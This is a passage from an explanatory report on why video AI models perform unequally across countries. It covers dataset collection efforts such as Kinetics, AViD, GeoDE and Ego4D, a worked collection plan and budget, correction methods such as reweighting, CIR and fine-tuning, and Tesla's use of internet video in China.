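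The companies that make the leading models do not publish the country mix of their training video. These studies therefore show that the models perform unequally, but they can't prove that a shortage of video from some countries is the reason. About half of the language-tagged videos in LAION-BVD, a public collection, are in English, but nobody outside the companies knows whether their private collections are similar.

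Training text is another plausible source of the gaps. Developers usually build a video-language model on top of a language model, so a low score in Telugu could come from a shortage of Telugu writing rather than Telugu video. Later training could also contribute, because developers adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and those ratings may reflect where the raters come from.

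Comparing models from different countries gives some evidence that training affects which countries a model does well on, but it can't show which part of training is responsible. In *MINERVA-Cultural*, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 7.4 points above its own average on the Taiwanese questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.1 points below its average and GPT-5 3.7 points below. More Chinese text, more Chinese video or more Chinese raters could each have produced this difference. Alibaba's video generator, Wan 2.2, shows no similar home advantage. With the longer prompts, it beat LTX-2 by 8.9 points on Chinese scenes and by 9.1 points on South African ones.

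Potter and colleagues noticed that VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from copyrighted training videos. A watermark can identify the company that supplied a clip, but it doesn't show how many clips came from each country. Stronger proof would require training the same model twice, on equal amounts of video with different country mixes, while keeping the text and all later training the same. Piergiovanni and Ryoo ran a simpler version of this comparison with a small network in 2020. Repeating it with a leading model would be extremely expensive, and only the companies that build such models have the data.

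## Collecting video from more countries

The easiest way to get video from more countries is to search for it in more languages. The Kinetics team added Portuguese queries for Kinetics-600 and Spanish ones for Kinetics-700. Latin America's share of the clips rose from 3.4% in the first edition to 7.7% in the 2020 edition, and Smaira and colleagues think the new queries were probably the reason.

These shares understate the effect because each edition also included clips from earlier ones. If the later editions kept all the earlier clips, Latin America supplied about 10% of the clips added for Kinetics-600 and 13% of those added for Kinetics-700, which is three or four times its original share.

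The new queries barely changed the results for Africa and Asia. Africa's share rose from 0.8% to 1.0%, and Asia's fell from 11.8% to 11.7%. By 2020 the team was also searching in French, which many people in West and Central Africa speak, and Portuguese is an official language of Angola and Mozambique. But a query presumably returns mostly video from the countries that upload the most in its language, such as Brazil for Portuguese. So a team that wants video from Senegal should search in Wolof as well as French, and include the names of Senegalese towns in its queries.

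The number of videos to check depends on the action. For the 2020 edition, the team searched for more clips of the 123 rarest classes, using synonyms and several forms of each verb. For "putting on sari", 32.5% of the candidate clips ended up in the dataset, the third-highest rate of the 123. For "coughing", the rate was 2.1%. At those rates, collecting 700 clips means checking about 2,200 candidates for "putting on sari" and 33,000 for "coughing". An action specific to one region can evidently be among the easiest to collect once someone adds it to the list, perhaps because it has a distinctive name and people film it on purpose.

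### More websites and 22 languages

Piergiovanni and Ryoo searched far more widely for AViD, translating their class names into 22 languages, including Swahili, Afrikaans, Hindi and Japanese, and searching Flickr, Instagram, the Chinese site Youku and others. They found 800,000 videos, from which annotators labelled or checked 500,000 clips. The final dataset contains 450,000 clips. Africa's share was 8.7%, compared with about 1% for Kinetics, though the two figures use different kinds of location data. Because the languages and websites changed together, it is unclear which contributed more.

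Piergiovanni and Ryoo kept only videos with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people copy a work under certain conditions. This allowed them to distribute the files themselves, so every laboratory gets the same clips. Some of these licences forbid commercial use or altered versions, so a company should check each clip's licence and, if possible, the original web page. Noh (2026) reports in *The Data We Don't See* that an audit of more than 1,800 AI datasets found over half of the licences were miscategorised.

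The copyright holder, usually the uploader, grants a Creative Commons licence, and the people in the video may not know about it. Piergiovanni and Ryoo therefore blurred every face they could detect, which reduced accuracy only slightly. The same network scored 48.2% on AViD with faces visible and 47.9% with faces blurred. After fine-tuning on HMDB51, the scores were 77.5% and 77.3%, and on Charades, a set of household videos, they were 42.1% and 41.7%.

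The AViD comparison is a little doubtful, because the paper also gives 47.9% and 48.2% as this network's results under two different scoring methods. The other two comparisons don't have that problem, but the HMDB51 and Charades clips still showed faces, so these scores measure how well a model learns from blurred video, not how well it recognises actions in it. Piergiovanni and Ryoo had also removed actions that depend on the face, such as smiling, from AViD, so its scores don't show how much blurring would reduce accuracy on those. (They mention toothbrushing as another removed action, but it is still in the published class list.)

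### Paying people to record

Searching the web can only find what people have chosen to upload. The alternative is to ask people to film ordinary things, though the best-documented example uses photographs. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 paid workers. The pictures are spread about evenly over six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The workers gave explicit permission for machine-learning use, and the team owns the copyright. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time.

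Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested whether the pictures improved a model. They trained one version on 38,353 images from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, and another on the same number, including 29,820 from GeoDE. On a separate set of household photographs from around the world, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. A simple average of the 13 classes they list gives 67% and 74%, so they may have weighted the classes. Accuracy fell for dustbins (76% to 68%) and stoves (89% to 85%).

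Even this dataset was shaped partly by convenience. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose countries where Appen, the company that recruited the workers, already had people, and most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Workers needed a phone that could run Appen's app and had to take their pictures in good light. Both requirements probably left out some of the poorest homes.

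*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos, totaling 674 hours, that Meta collected through vendors from 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. All the participants agreed to let their videos be used to assess AI models, and they can withdraw at any time. Developers may train on the videos but not on certain labels, including age, gender and disability.

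Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), the data card for the collection, lists its sampling method as "Unsampled", and the participants are skewed by region, age and gender. None are from Africa or Europe. Most are under 40, and the median age is 25 in India and 34 in the United States. The participants in India include many more men than women. The videos show people talking or reading aloud, mostly indoors, so they are useful for testing speech and face models but include very few household actions.

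Ego4D is much better for actions. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-year project by Facebook and 13 universities in which 931 people in nine countries recorded 3,670 hours of daily life with head-mounted cameras. Under the usual terms, participants could review and cut their own video and withdraw at any time. The universities blurred faces and other identifying details where people had not agreed to appear.

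Preparing the video took more work than recording it. Annotators spent more than 250,000 hours on Ego4D, or about 68 hours for every hour of video. At Carnegie Mellon University, removing identifying details from 500 hours of video took 780 hours of manual work, and some outdoor video took ten times its running time.

Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that most Ego4D participants lived in cities or college towns. Country labels can also be misleading. All 66 participants in Saudi Arabia belonged to one university community and filmed on its campus. Only three gave Saudi Arabia as their country of birth, while 12 gave China and nine gave Russia. An auditor who counted Ego4D's hours by country would still think Saudi Arabia was well covered. Rwanda had only 14 participants, and 108 of the 138 in India described themselves as southern Indian.

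Ego4D has about four hours of video per person, while Casual Conversations v2 has about seven minutes. Long recordings capture how one activity leads to another, but short recordings of more people are better for measuring accuracy.

### Broadcasters' archives in South Korea

Broadcasters own decades of local footage with recorded dates and titles, and South Korea has done much to make it available. In 2025 the science ministry and an industry association chose four groups to turn broadcast video into training data. VentureSquare's *Crowdworks wins contract to build AI training data for broadcast video* reports a budget of 19.32 billion won (roughly $14 million), split equally among the groups. The broadcaster MBC hosts one group. Another broadcaster, KBS, leads a group that includes a heritage agency and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, according to Asia Business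 Daily's *National Heritage Promotion Agency Selected for "AI Training Data Construction Project"*.

In August 2026 the broadcasting regulator opened about 1.17 million items to the public (Park, 2026, *방송영상 AI 학습 데이터 117만 건, 국민에 개방*). The items include people, backgrounds, objects, typefaces and subtitles, so the total is not a count of video clips. Anyone can apply to use them free for education or research, inside a secure computing environment. Copyright, performers' rights and people's rights over their own image had made such footage hard to use. The regulator's 2027 budget proposal includes another 10 billion won for a pilot project of the same kind (Park, 2026, *방미통위 내년 예산 2977억원…방송·미디어 AX에 투자 확대*).

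Commercial use has been more contentious. KBS, MBC and a third broadcaster, SBS, sued Naver in January 2025 for training a model on their news articles without permission, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Terrestrial Broadcasters File Copyright Infringement Claims Against Naver*. In February 2026 they sued OpenAI on similar grounds, the same newspaper reports in *Three Terrestrial Broadcasters File First Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Between the two lawsuits, KBS began working with Naver Cloud on the public project, so it seems to object to the terms rather than to AI training itself. The broadcasters have asked a presidential council for help with such terms, according to MLex's *South Korean broadcasters request system for 'rational' content deals with AI firms* (2026).

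The culture ministry has since drafted two standard contracts for AI training, one for licensing a work and one for transferring its copyright. *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to issue final versions by the end of 2026. A licence can be limited to one purpose or a few years, so the owner can refuse the next use or charge for it. After a transfer, the new owner makes those decisions.

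Either contract pays the copyright holder, which for television is usually the broadcaster or producer. A market trader who appears in the background of a documentary gets nothing and has no say. Noh argues that countries without rules for their own cultural data let others set the terms. That is a good reason to have such rules, but national control doesn't guarantee the people on screen any influence.

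It is also uncertain how well South Korea's approach would work elsewhere. South Korea had the money, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored highest there among the locales in *MINERVA-Cultural*. A broadcaster in a poorer country may have unlabelled tapes and no budget to digitise them. Foreign developers could pay for the digitising in return for a limited licence, with the broadcaster keeping the digital copies.

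| Source | Coverage | Main cost | Consent of people filmed | Licence | Remaining skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics with extra queries | YouTube, four languages | Checking candidate clips | None | Links to videos only | Africa still about 1% |
| AViD | Several sites, 22 languages | Checking 500,000 clips | None, but faces blurred | Creative Commons | Limited to openly licensed uploads |
| GeoDE (photographs) | Six regions, 19 main countries | $1.08 per image | Photographers agreed; few people in shot | Team owns copyright | People with suitable phones |
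| Casual Conversations v2 | Seven countries | Paying and recording 5,567 people | Yes, with withdrawal | Limited; some labels barred from training | Young people, indoors |
| Ego4D | Nine countries | Over 250,000 hours of annotation | Yes for wearers; most bystanders blurred | Project's own licence | Cities and college towns |
| South Korean archives | One country | 19.32 billion won | Depends on the original programme | Free for education and research, in a secure environment | What broadcasters chose to film |

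### Changing the class list and the annotators

More footage doesn't help much if the class list stays the same. AViD's search terms were translations of class names from Kinetics and two other datasets. A Swahili search for "carving pumpkin" may well find someone carving a pumpkin, but it won't find an East African activity that the list lacks. Annotators later added 159 classes, but the examples the paper gives, which are medical procedures, gardening and go-karting, aren't particular to any culture.

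Requiring a minimum number of clips per class can remove local actions again. When a narrow action had too few clips, for example fewer than ten, Piergiovanni and Ryoo put them into a broader class, so clips of people cutting strawberries went into "cutting fruit". That merge is sensible, but if a dataset has little video from Ethiopia, the same rule could merge a distinctive part of the coffee ceremony into "making coffee". A better rule would count clips within each country, or keep the local name as a second label.

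The definitions given to workers also need testing. Workers for GeoDE sent in few pictures of stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues explained that they meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. The workers then sent more, but the new definition, read literally, excludes charcoal and wood stoves, which are common in many of the places the dataset was supposed to cover.

Ego4D used a more flexible method. Its list of activities to film came from a survey of how Americans spend their time, but its labels came from the footage. Two annotators independently described each clip in their own words, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 115 verbs and 478 nouns, so nobody had to reject a clip for not matching a list. However, the annotators all worked at two sites in Africa, and Grauman and colleagues warn that the annotators' local word choices affect the descriptions. An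 annotator in Kigali may be no better at naming a Japanese kitchen tool than one in Ohio. People from the place where a clip was filmed should describe it, preferably in their own language before translation.

### Stereotypes, capital cities and surveillance

Video collected to represent a country may reinforce stereotypes about it. Carnegie Mellon's researchers in Rwanda tried to record tasks as people there usually do them, such as washing clothes by hand. This corrects for datasets that mostly show washing machines, but if every Rwandan laundry clip shows hand-washing, a model can learn that Rwandans don't own machines. Official collections have a similar problem. South Korea's culture ministry is releasing five datasets for AI, including traditional music and tourism, according to *문체부, 국악·관광 등 AI 데이터 5종 개방* (Lee, 2026). They may be excellent for a model that answers questions about Korean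 music, but a model that detects falls needs video of ordinary bedrooms. Researchers can address this by asking participants to film what they would have done anyway, and by checking whether the results match household surveys.

Another objection is that people in capitals and richer households end up representing whole countries. This happened even in Ego4D, a careful project, and paying participants does not prevent it. Quotas can prevent it if the team sets them before recruiting and reports which ones it failed to fill.

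The surveillance objection is harder to answer. Piergiovanni and Ryoo concede that AViD could help malicious users build systems to monitor people, and reply that they blurred faces and removed actions that depend on seeing the face. Blurring protects the people in the dataset, but not those who are later monitored using a model trained on it. A camera system can flag people who kneel to pray without recognising their faces, and training on local video would make it better at this.

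Leaving a country out of a dataset does little to protect its people, because their police can still buy a less accurate model and act on its mistakes. A collector can reduce the risk by recording only the actions the product needs, leaving out religious and political activity, and forbidding surveillance in the licence, although a government may ignore the licence. Where government surveillance is a serious danger, a small private dataset for one hospital is easier to justify than a public one.

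### A collection plan for a small team

Suppose a team of three wants to test and improve a model that recognises household activities in older people's homes. The country and prices in this example are invented. The team plans to recruit 400 people and have each record six of twelve activities, which gives 2,400 clips.

Recruiting whoever responds first would be easier, but the resulting sample would be unpredictable. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of chat histories rather than video, recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing site, with no quotas for age, gender, education or rural residence. India supplied 44.5% of them, far above an equal share of 25% but well below its share of the four countries' combined population, which is about two-thirds. The team collecting video has to choose a target before it can tell whether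 its sample meets that target.

Here the team gives the capital more places than its population would justify, so that it has enough clips there to examine:

| Place | Share of population | Participants | Of these, for testing | For training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 10% | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Other towns | 30% | 120 | 45 | 75 |
| Rural areas | 60% | 200 | 75 | 125 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 150 | 250 |

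In each place, half of the participants should be women, half should come from households below the median income, and at least half should be over 60, because the product is for older people. No recruiter should supply more than 20 participants, so that one person's friends don't make up too much of the sample.

The 150 people in the test group provide six clips each, or 900 in total. With the intracluster correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the design effect is 2.5, so the 900 clips are equivalent to about 360 independent ones. That is enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 70% to 60%, given an equally large comparison set from a country where the model already works. It isn't enough to detect the same drop in each place separately. The capital's 180 test clips are equivalent to only 72 independent ones, so its accuracy would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

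Because the capital has extra places, the national figure needs to be weighted by population. If accuracy is 75% in the capital, 68% in other towns and 60% in rural areas, the unweighted average over the test clips is 65.4%, and the weighted average is 63.9%.

The budget might look like this:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 400 × $20 | $8,000 |
| Local coordinators | 3 people × 2 months × $1,000 | $6,000 |
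| Phones to lend | 20 × $100 | $2,000 |
| Labelling | 2 annotators × 2,400 clips × 3 minutes, at $6 an hour | $1,440 |
| Privacy review | 200 hours × $6 | $1,200 |
| Total | | $18,640 |

This comes to nearly $8 a clip, about seven times the price of a GeoDE photograph. The privacy estimate is based on 20 hours of video (30 seconds per clip) and ten hours of work per hour of video. That rate is Ego4D's figure for difficult outdoor footage, and indoor video should need less work.

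The order of work matters as much as the quotas:

1. Film 20 people from all three places, and ask them what they call each activity and what is missing from the list. Revise the list before recruiting anyone else.
2. Offer separate choices on the consent form for testing, training, commercial use and publication. Get consent from everyone else in the home who might appear. Explain that withdrawing removes a clip from later versions of the dataset, but not from a model that has already learned from it.
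3. Pay at least the local minimum wage for all the time involved, including travel and instructions, and pay people who later withdraw. Very high pay can push poor households into filming things they would rather keep private.
4. Lend phones to people who don't have a suitable one, and record some clips with the camera the product will use.
5. Assign each person to testing or training before labelling starts, and keep all of that person's clips together.
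6. Check the quotas every week. If rural recruitment is slow, extend the deadline or hire another local recruiter, and don't fill the empty places with people from the capital.

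## Correcting a model when local video is scarce

Collecting local video takes months, and a developer may have only a few dozen clips or none yet. Several methods can reduce an accuracy gap in the meantime, but those that need no local video usually gain only a few percentage points.

### Giving rare clips more weight

A developer with few African clips can make each one count more in training by multiplying the model's error on every clip by an importance weight. A clip's weight is its region's share of the target population divided by that region's share of the dataset, which is the inverse of the representation ratio.

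Large weights make a model depend heavily on a few clips. The effective sample size measures the cost:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of clip i. If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of clips. The table weights Kinetics-700-2020 to match world population, using the upload locations from Smaira and colleagues and the population shares given earlier. The last two columns show a milder version that uses the square root of each weight.

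| Region | Importance weight | Square-root weight | Influence on training with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18.8 | 4.3 | 6% |
| Asia | 5.0 | 2.2 | 38% |
| Latin America | 1.05 | 1.03 | 11% |
| Europe | 0.46 | 0.68 | 19% |
| Oceania | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2% |
| North America | 0.08 | 0.29 | 23% |

Full weights reduce the effective sample size to about 15% of the actual number of clips. For every 100 clips, the weights add up to about 100 and their squares to about 661, so the effective size is 100²/661, or about 15. The 583,000 clips with a known location are therefore equivalent to about 88,000 equally weighted ones. African clips are 1% of the total but contribute more than half of the sum of squares, and Asian clips contribute nearly all the rest. Square-root weights keep the effective size at 48% of the actual number, but African clips then carry 6% of the total weight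 instead of 19%.

The 15% figure is exact for a weighted average, such as an accuracy score, when all the clips are equally noisy. It is only a rough guide for training. A large network may learn to classify every training clip correctly, and the weights then make little difference because there are few errors left to multiply.

Weighting can't help when a class has no African clips. When it has a few, weighting magnifies their faults. A mislabelled African clip counts more than 200 times as much as a mislabelled North American one, and a tourist's safari video counts as much as a resident's video of a kitchen. The developer also needs a location for each clip, not just totals for the dataset.

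### Training for places the model has never seen

Domain generalisation means training a model to work in places that are missing from its training data. Plizzari and colleagues designed a method for this called Cross-Instance Reconstruction (CIR) and tried it on their ARGO1M tests. In each test, they withheld one activity and one location from training. CIR rebuilds each training clip from other clips, mostly from other places. For example, it rebuilt a clip of someone painting during building work in Italy partly from clips of arts and crafts in India.

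It works as follows:

1. A fixed network, pre-trained on Kinetics, turns each clip into a long list of numbers. A small trainable network shortens the list to 512 numbers, written f(vᵢ) for clip i.
2. Training uses batches of 128 clips. CIR gives clip i a similarity score cᵢⱼ with every other clip j in the batch, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1: aᵢⱼ = exp(cᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(cᵢₖ). A clip can't be used to rebuild itself.
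3. The reconstruction of clip i is the weighted sum of the other clips, rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(vⱼ).
4. The network learns to match each reconstruction to the written description of the original clip, such as "He turns the lawn mower".
5. A second reconstruction, with simpler similarity scores, goes to the action classifier, which has to name the original clip's action.
6. The classifier also has to name the action from the clip itself, as in ordinary training.

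Each of the last three steps has a loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse and that training tries to reduce. For the text step, let tᵢ be the description of clip i in numerical form, s the cosine similarity and τ a constant that the model learns. The loss for one clip is

−log [exp(s(rᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(rᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)],

which is low when the reconstruction is closer to its own description than to the others in the batch. A matching term does the same in reverse, starting from the description. With L_text for the sum of the two, L_rebuilt for the loss on the second reconstruction and L_clip for the ordinary loss, the total is

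L = L_clip + L_text + 0.5 L_rebuilt.

After training, the model needs only the video. On average, 9% of a batch comes from the same location as the clip being rebuilt, so reconstruction works best if the network represents the same action with similar numbers wherever it takes place.

Older methods try to remove signs of location from those numbers. In adversarial training (DANN), a second network learns to predict the location from the numbers, and the first learns to produce numbers that make the prediction fail. Distribution matching makes the numbers from different locations more similar. CORAL matches their averages and covariances, while MMD uses a more general measure of the difference between distributions. All three methods also try to remove signs of the activity, and they need location and activity labels for every training clip. CIR needs neither label, but it needs the written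 descriptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | DANN | CORAL | MMD | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, Pennsylvania | 20.8 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| Cleaning, Minnesota | 22.4 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| Knitting, India | 18.7 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Shopping, India | 22.1 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Building, Pennsylvania | 20.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 24.9 |
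| Mechanic, Saudi Arabia | 23.5 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| Sport, Colombia | 19.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| Cooking, Japan | 24.8 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Arts and crafts, Italy | 22.8 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 25.7 |
| Games, Indiana | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.9 |
| Average | 21.8 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 25.2 |

CIR had the highest accuracy on all ten tests and gained 3.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 for the other three methods. Some of this gain comes from the descriptions, since adding them to ordinary training produced about half of CIR's gain on the five largest tests.

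The gain was also smaller on the six tests outside the United States (2.7 points) than on the four American ones (4.6 points). Much of that difference comes from the Indiana test, so it may be chance, but there is no sign here that CIR is especially good at closing gaps between countries.

Newer methods have not done much better. *Egocentric zone-aware action recognition across environments* (2024) describes a method that performs about as well as CIR. *Ego4OOD* reports 24.4% for a two-layer network that uses no text and learns a separate yes-or-no decision for each action, compared with 24.8% for CIR without text. Ambiguous labels may limit all of these methods. In one clip, someone brings down an iron, and the correct label is "bring", although "lower" is also an option.

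Adding sound may help as much as changing the method. *Integrating Audio Narrations to Strengthen Domain Generalization in Multimodal First-Person Action Recognition* (Gungor and Kovashka, 2024) used the roughly 60% of ARGO1M clips that have sound. On five of the tests, adding sound raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 30.6% to 32.7%. This may be because pouring, for example, sounds much the same whether the liquid is paint or water. When both models used sound, CIR's advantage over ordinary training across all ten tests was only 1.2 points.

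### Altering or generating video

Simple edits to existing footage can imitate some local conditions. If people in the target country mostly film on cheap phones, the developer can blur and compress the training clips to match. For countries that drive on the left, *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes pre-training two steering models on mirrored American video. Mirrored video alone led to misinterpretations, but after further training on real left-hand driving, the models' errors were 15.8% and 7.2% lower than those of models trained without the mirrored video.

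Text-to-video models can generate new clips. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Video Generation in Enhancing Data-Limited Action Understanding*, generated 128 clips for each action and trained three recognition models on them, without using any real clips from the test datasets. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The benefit shrank as they added real clips, but it persisted with 16 real clips per class on HMDB51.

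They did not compare countries, and would need to change their prompts to do so. For each action, they asked GPT-4o for four suitable settings and 16 descriptions of people physically suited to it. If the descriptions for capoeira are mostly of dark-skinned people, the generated clips will teach the model to use skin tone as a clue to the action. Choosing settings and people independently of the action would avoid this.

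Generated video is probably better at showing unfamiliar rooms than unfamiliar gestures. In tests by Rani and colleagues, the best average score with detailed prompts was 69.3% for setting and 52.1% for behaviour. Generated images also lack variety. Basu and colleagues found that real images were 2.7 times as varied as still images generated to show particular subjects in particular countries. Generated videos of kitchens in Lagos could therefore all show much the same kitchen.

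Training on a mix of synthetic and real material usually works better than training on synthetic material alone. *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion* (2026) reports that synthetic images helped a great deal when there were few real photographs of number plates. Models trained only on synthetic plates made from templates recognised fewer than half of the real plates.

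### Using unlabelled local clips

Unlabelled clips are much cheaper than labelled ones, and they can show how unfamiliar a place is to a model before anyone tests the model's accuracy there. *Ego4OOD* compares first-person video from eight locations by measuring the distance between their typical features. India's average distance from the other locations is 6.30, while the averages for the other seven range from 1.34 to 1.72. The Indian kitchens have noticeably different walls, utensils and layouts.

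A location's distance from the others is a useful warning that a model may do badly there, but testing the model there is more reliable. CIR's accuracy was 46% in India, below its eight-location average of 56%, but only 26% in a Facebook research office, which was not unusually distant. The paper's difficulty score makes India look less exceptional because it adds twice the spread of each location's distances, and for the other seven locations most of that spread probably comes from their distance to India.

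Developers can also train on unlabelled local clips, which is called domain adaptation. The adversarial and matching methods above can pull these clips towards labelled foreign ones. This can go wrong if the two sets show different mixes of actions. If 60% of the local clips showed cooking but only 20% of the foreign ones did, matching the two sets would push some local cooking clips towards foreign clips of other actions. Such an imbalance is realistic, since *Ego4OOD* notes that much of the Indian video in Ego4D shows people preparing food.

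Unlabelled material can also improve a generator. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) discusses a medical example in which researchers trained an image generator on outside collections that included unlabelled images from the place of use, then generated extra examples of under-represented groups. The generator could help because its training included images that the diagnostic model had not been trained on. It could also introduce its own biases, so the developer still needs real local clips for testing.

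A fair trial compares the same model without adaptation, after adaptation on unlabelled clips, and after adaptation on labelled ones. *RoCA* (2025) does this for driving models trained in one city and used in another. If adaptation on unlabelled clips gives most of the improvement, the developer can avoid paying for labels.

### Reference text and examples for video-language models

A video-language model can use local information supplied in the prompt without further training. Naming the country is the simplest method, and it improved answers in tests by Schneider and colleagues. A system can also search for an article about a festival and include it with the question, or show the model a few labelled local clips first.

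There is little evidence from video for the last two. According to *RAVENEA* (2025), a benchmark that uses still images, retrieved text helps language models answer cultural questions, but researchers have done little work on questions that involve pictures.

Whether reference text helps should depend on why the model fails. *MINERVA-Cultural* concludes that the main difficulty is reasoning about culture rather than a lack of visual information, which suggests that an article would help. But most of the errors it counted were errors of perception. If a model focuses on the wrong lamp in a video, the text has to describe the right lamp rather than give its history. The model may also retrieve the wrong article if the search relies on its misreading of the video.

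A developer can test this by comparing three prompts: one with the relevant local text, one with an equally long text about something else from the same country, and one with neither. If the first two improve the model's output equally over the third, the local text probably helped only by identifying the country.

Switching to a larger model may not help. Varimalla and colleagues found that larger versions of the models they tested did no better on American and Chinese social norms, and they recommend training on more culturally varied video.

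### Fine-tuning on labelled local clips

Fine-tuning usually needs the most local data, but labelled clips can also bring the largest gains. The table shows the results of Gungor and Kovashka's models on five of the ARGO1M tests. The first two columns are for models trained without any clips from the test activity or the test location. The third is for an ordinary model whose training set also included clips from the same location, the same activity or both.

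| Test | Ordinary training | Their own method | Ordinary training with related clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, Japan | 30.7% | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Arts and crafts, Italy | 31.8% | 32.7% | 52.5% |
| Shopping, India | 34.2% | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| Cleaning, Minnesota | 32.4% | 33.5% | 40.4% |
| Mechanic, Saudi Arabia | 34.7% | 36.0% | 36.5% |
| Average | 32.7% | 34.1% | 46.7% |

Related clips added 14 points on average, ten times as much as the better method. The gain was 28 points for cooking in Japan but less than two for mechanics in Saudi Arabia, so a small trial batch is worthwhile before paying for a large one. These models also learned from all the clips together, so adding related clips later through fine-tuning may help less. If some people appeared in both the training and test clips, the models may have gained by recognising their homes.

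A strong pre-trained model may need very few examples. Li, Luo and colleagues compared several methods of fine-tuning CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, on UCF101. CLIP scored 63.6% without fine-tuning, and several methods reached 90% or more with eight real clips per class. But UCF101 is a much easier test than ARGO1M, and it doesn't separate clips by country.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *GLaVE-Cap* (2025) reports slight declines on two general video tests after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detailed video descriptions, and larger declines for versions fine-tuned on three other datasets. *CultureVLM* (2025) reports almost no change on general tests after fine-tuning on cultural images from more than 100 countries. Neither result shows what happens to accuracy in other countries, so the developer should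 repeat the regional test after fine-tuning.

A small loss of accuracy elsewhere can outweigh a large local gain. If fine-tuning raises accuracy by 8 points for the 10% of users in a new country and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else, average accuracy falls by 0.1 points. The developer can avoid this by keeping a separate version for each country. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) suggests two other options for driving models: low-rank updates, which change the model through a small number of extra parameters, and replay, which mixes some of the old training material with the new. It also reports that current driving models degrade sharply in new places.

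### Tesla's use of internet video in China

Tesla trains its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on video from its customers' cars. On an earnings call in January 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said that Tesla could not do this with Chinese video because China would not let it export the video and the US government would not let it train in China. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*, quotes Musk as saying that Tesla's solution was to find videos of Chinese streets on the internet and train on them.

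The reports that Tesla used internet video are therefore accurate, at least by Musk's own account, but it is less clear how Tesla used it. In a post the following month, quoted by Teslarati, Musk said that Tesla had used "publicly available video on the Internet of roads and signs in China" to train in a simulator. That could mean Tesla copied the signs and road layouts into simulated streets rather than training on the clips directly. Tesla does not appear to have published how much video it used or where the video came from.

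Tesla's system launched in China on 25 February 2025 and soon broke local traffic rules. Automotive World reports that one blogger's car got seven fines in a single drive, for offences such as driving in bicycle lanes and going straight from turning lanes. A state-owned news outlet then compared the system with two Chinese ones. Tesla's committed 34 violations and needed 24 driver interventions. Li Auto's committed 14 and needed nine, and Aito's committed 14 and needed 12.

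Tesla had paused a free trial of the system by late March. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) notes that new rules had made such software updates subject to official approval, so the pause doesn't show that the training had failed.

A test in July 2025 had the opposite result. The state broadcaster CCTV and the car website Dongchedi tested 36 cars in hazardous highway situations. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*, two Tesla models each passed five of the six scenarios, while the best Chinese cars passed three. Musk said Tesla had done this with "no local training data", presumably not counting the internet video.

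Six scenarios are too few to rank the cars reliably, and the two Teslas failed different ones. Bridging News reports that Dongchedi said the results did not represent the systems' overall abilities. The tests also measured different skills. American training should help with a broken-down vehicle on a highway, which is much the same hazard in China as in Texas, but bus lanes with changing hours and lanes reserved for turning depend on local rules and signs. Nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without the internet video, so the video's effect is unknown.

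Tesla has since gained a better source of local video. In February 2026 it confirmed that it had opened a training centre in China, and Electrek reports in *Tesla now has AI training capability in China* that the centre allows it to learn from local driving. On 4 December 2026 the company announced an upgrade that adds city driving, including intersections, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). TechNode reports in *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) that drivers must still supervise it at all times and take over at highway toll stations. If the new version breaks fewer traffic rules, the reason could be local video, nearly two years of other software changes, or both.

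### Which correction suits which cause

| Cause of the gap | Correction to try | Local data needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few local clips, but every action is present | Square-root weights | None beyond the dataset, but clip locations must be known | Depends on the same few clips |
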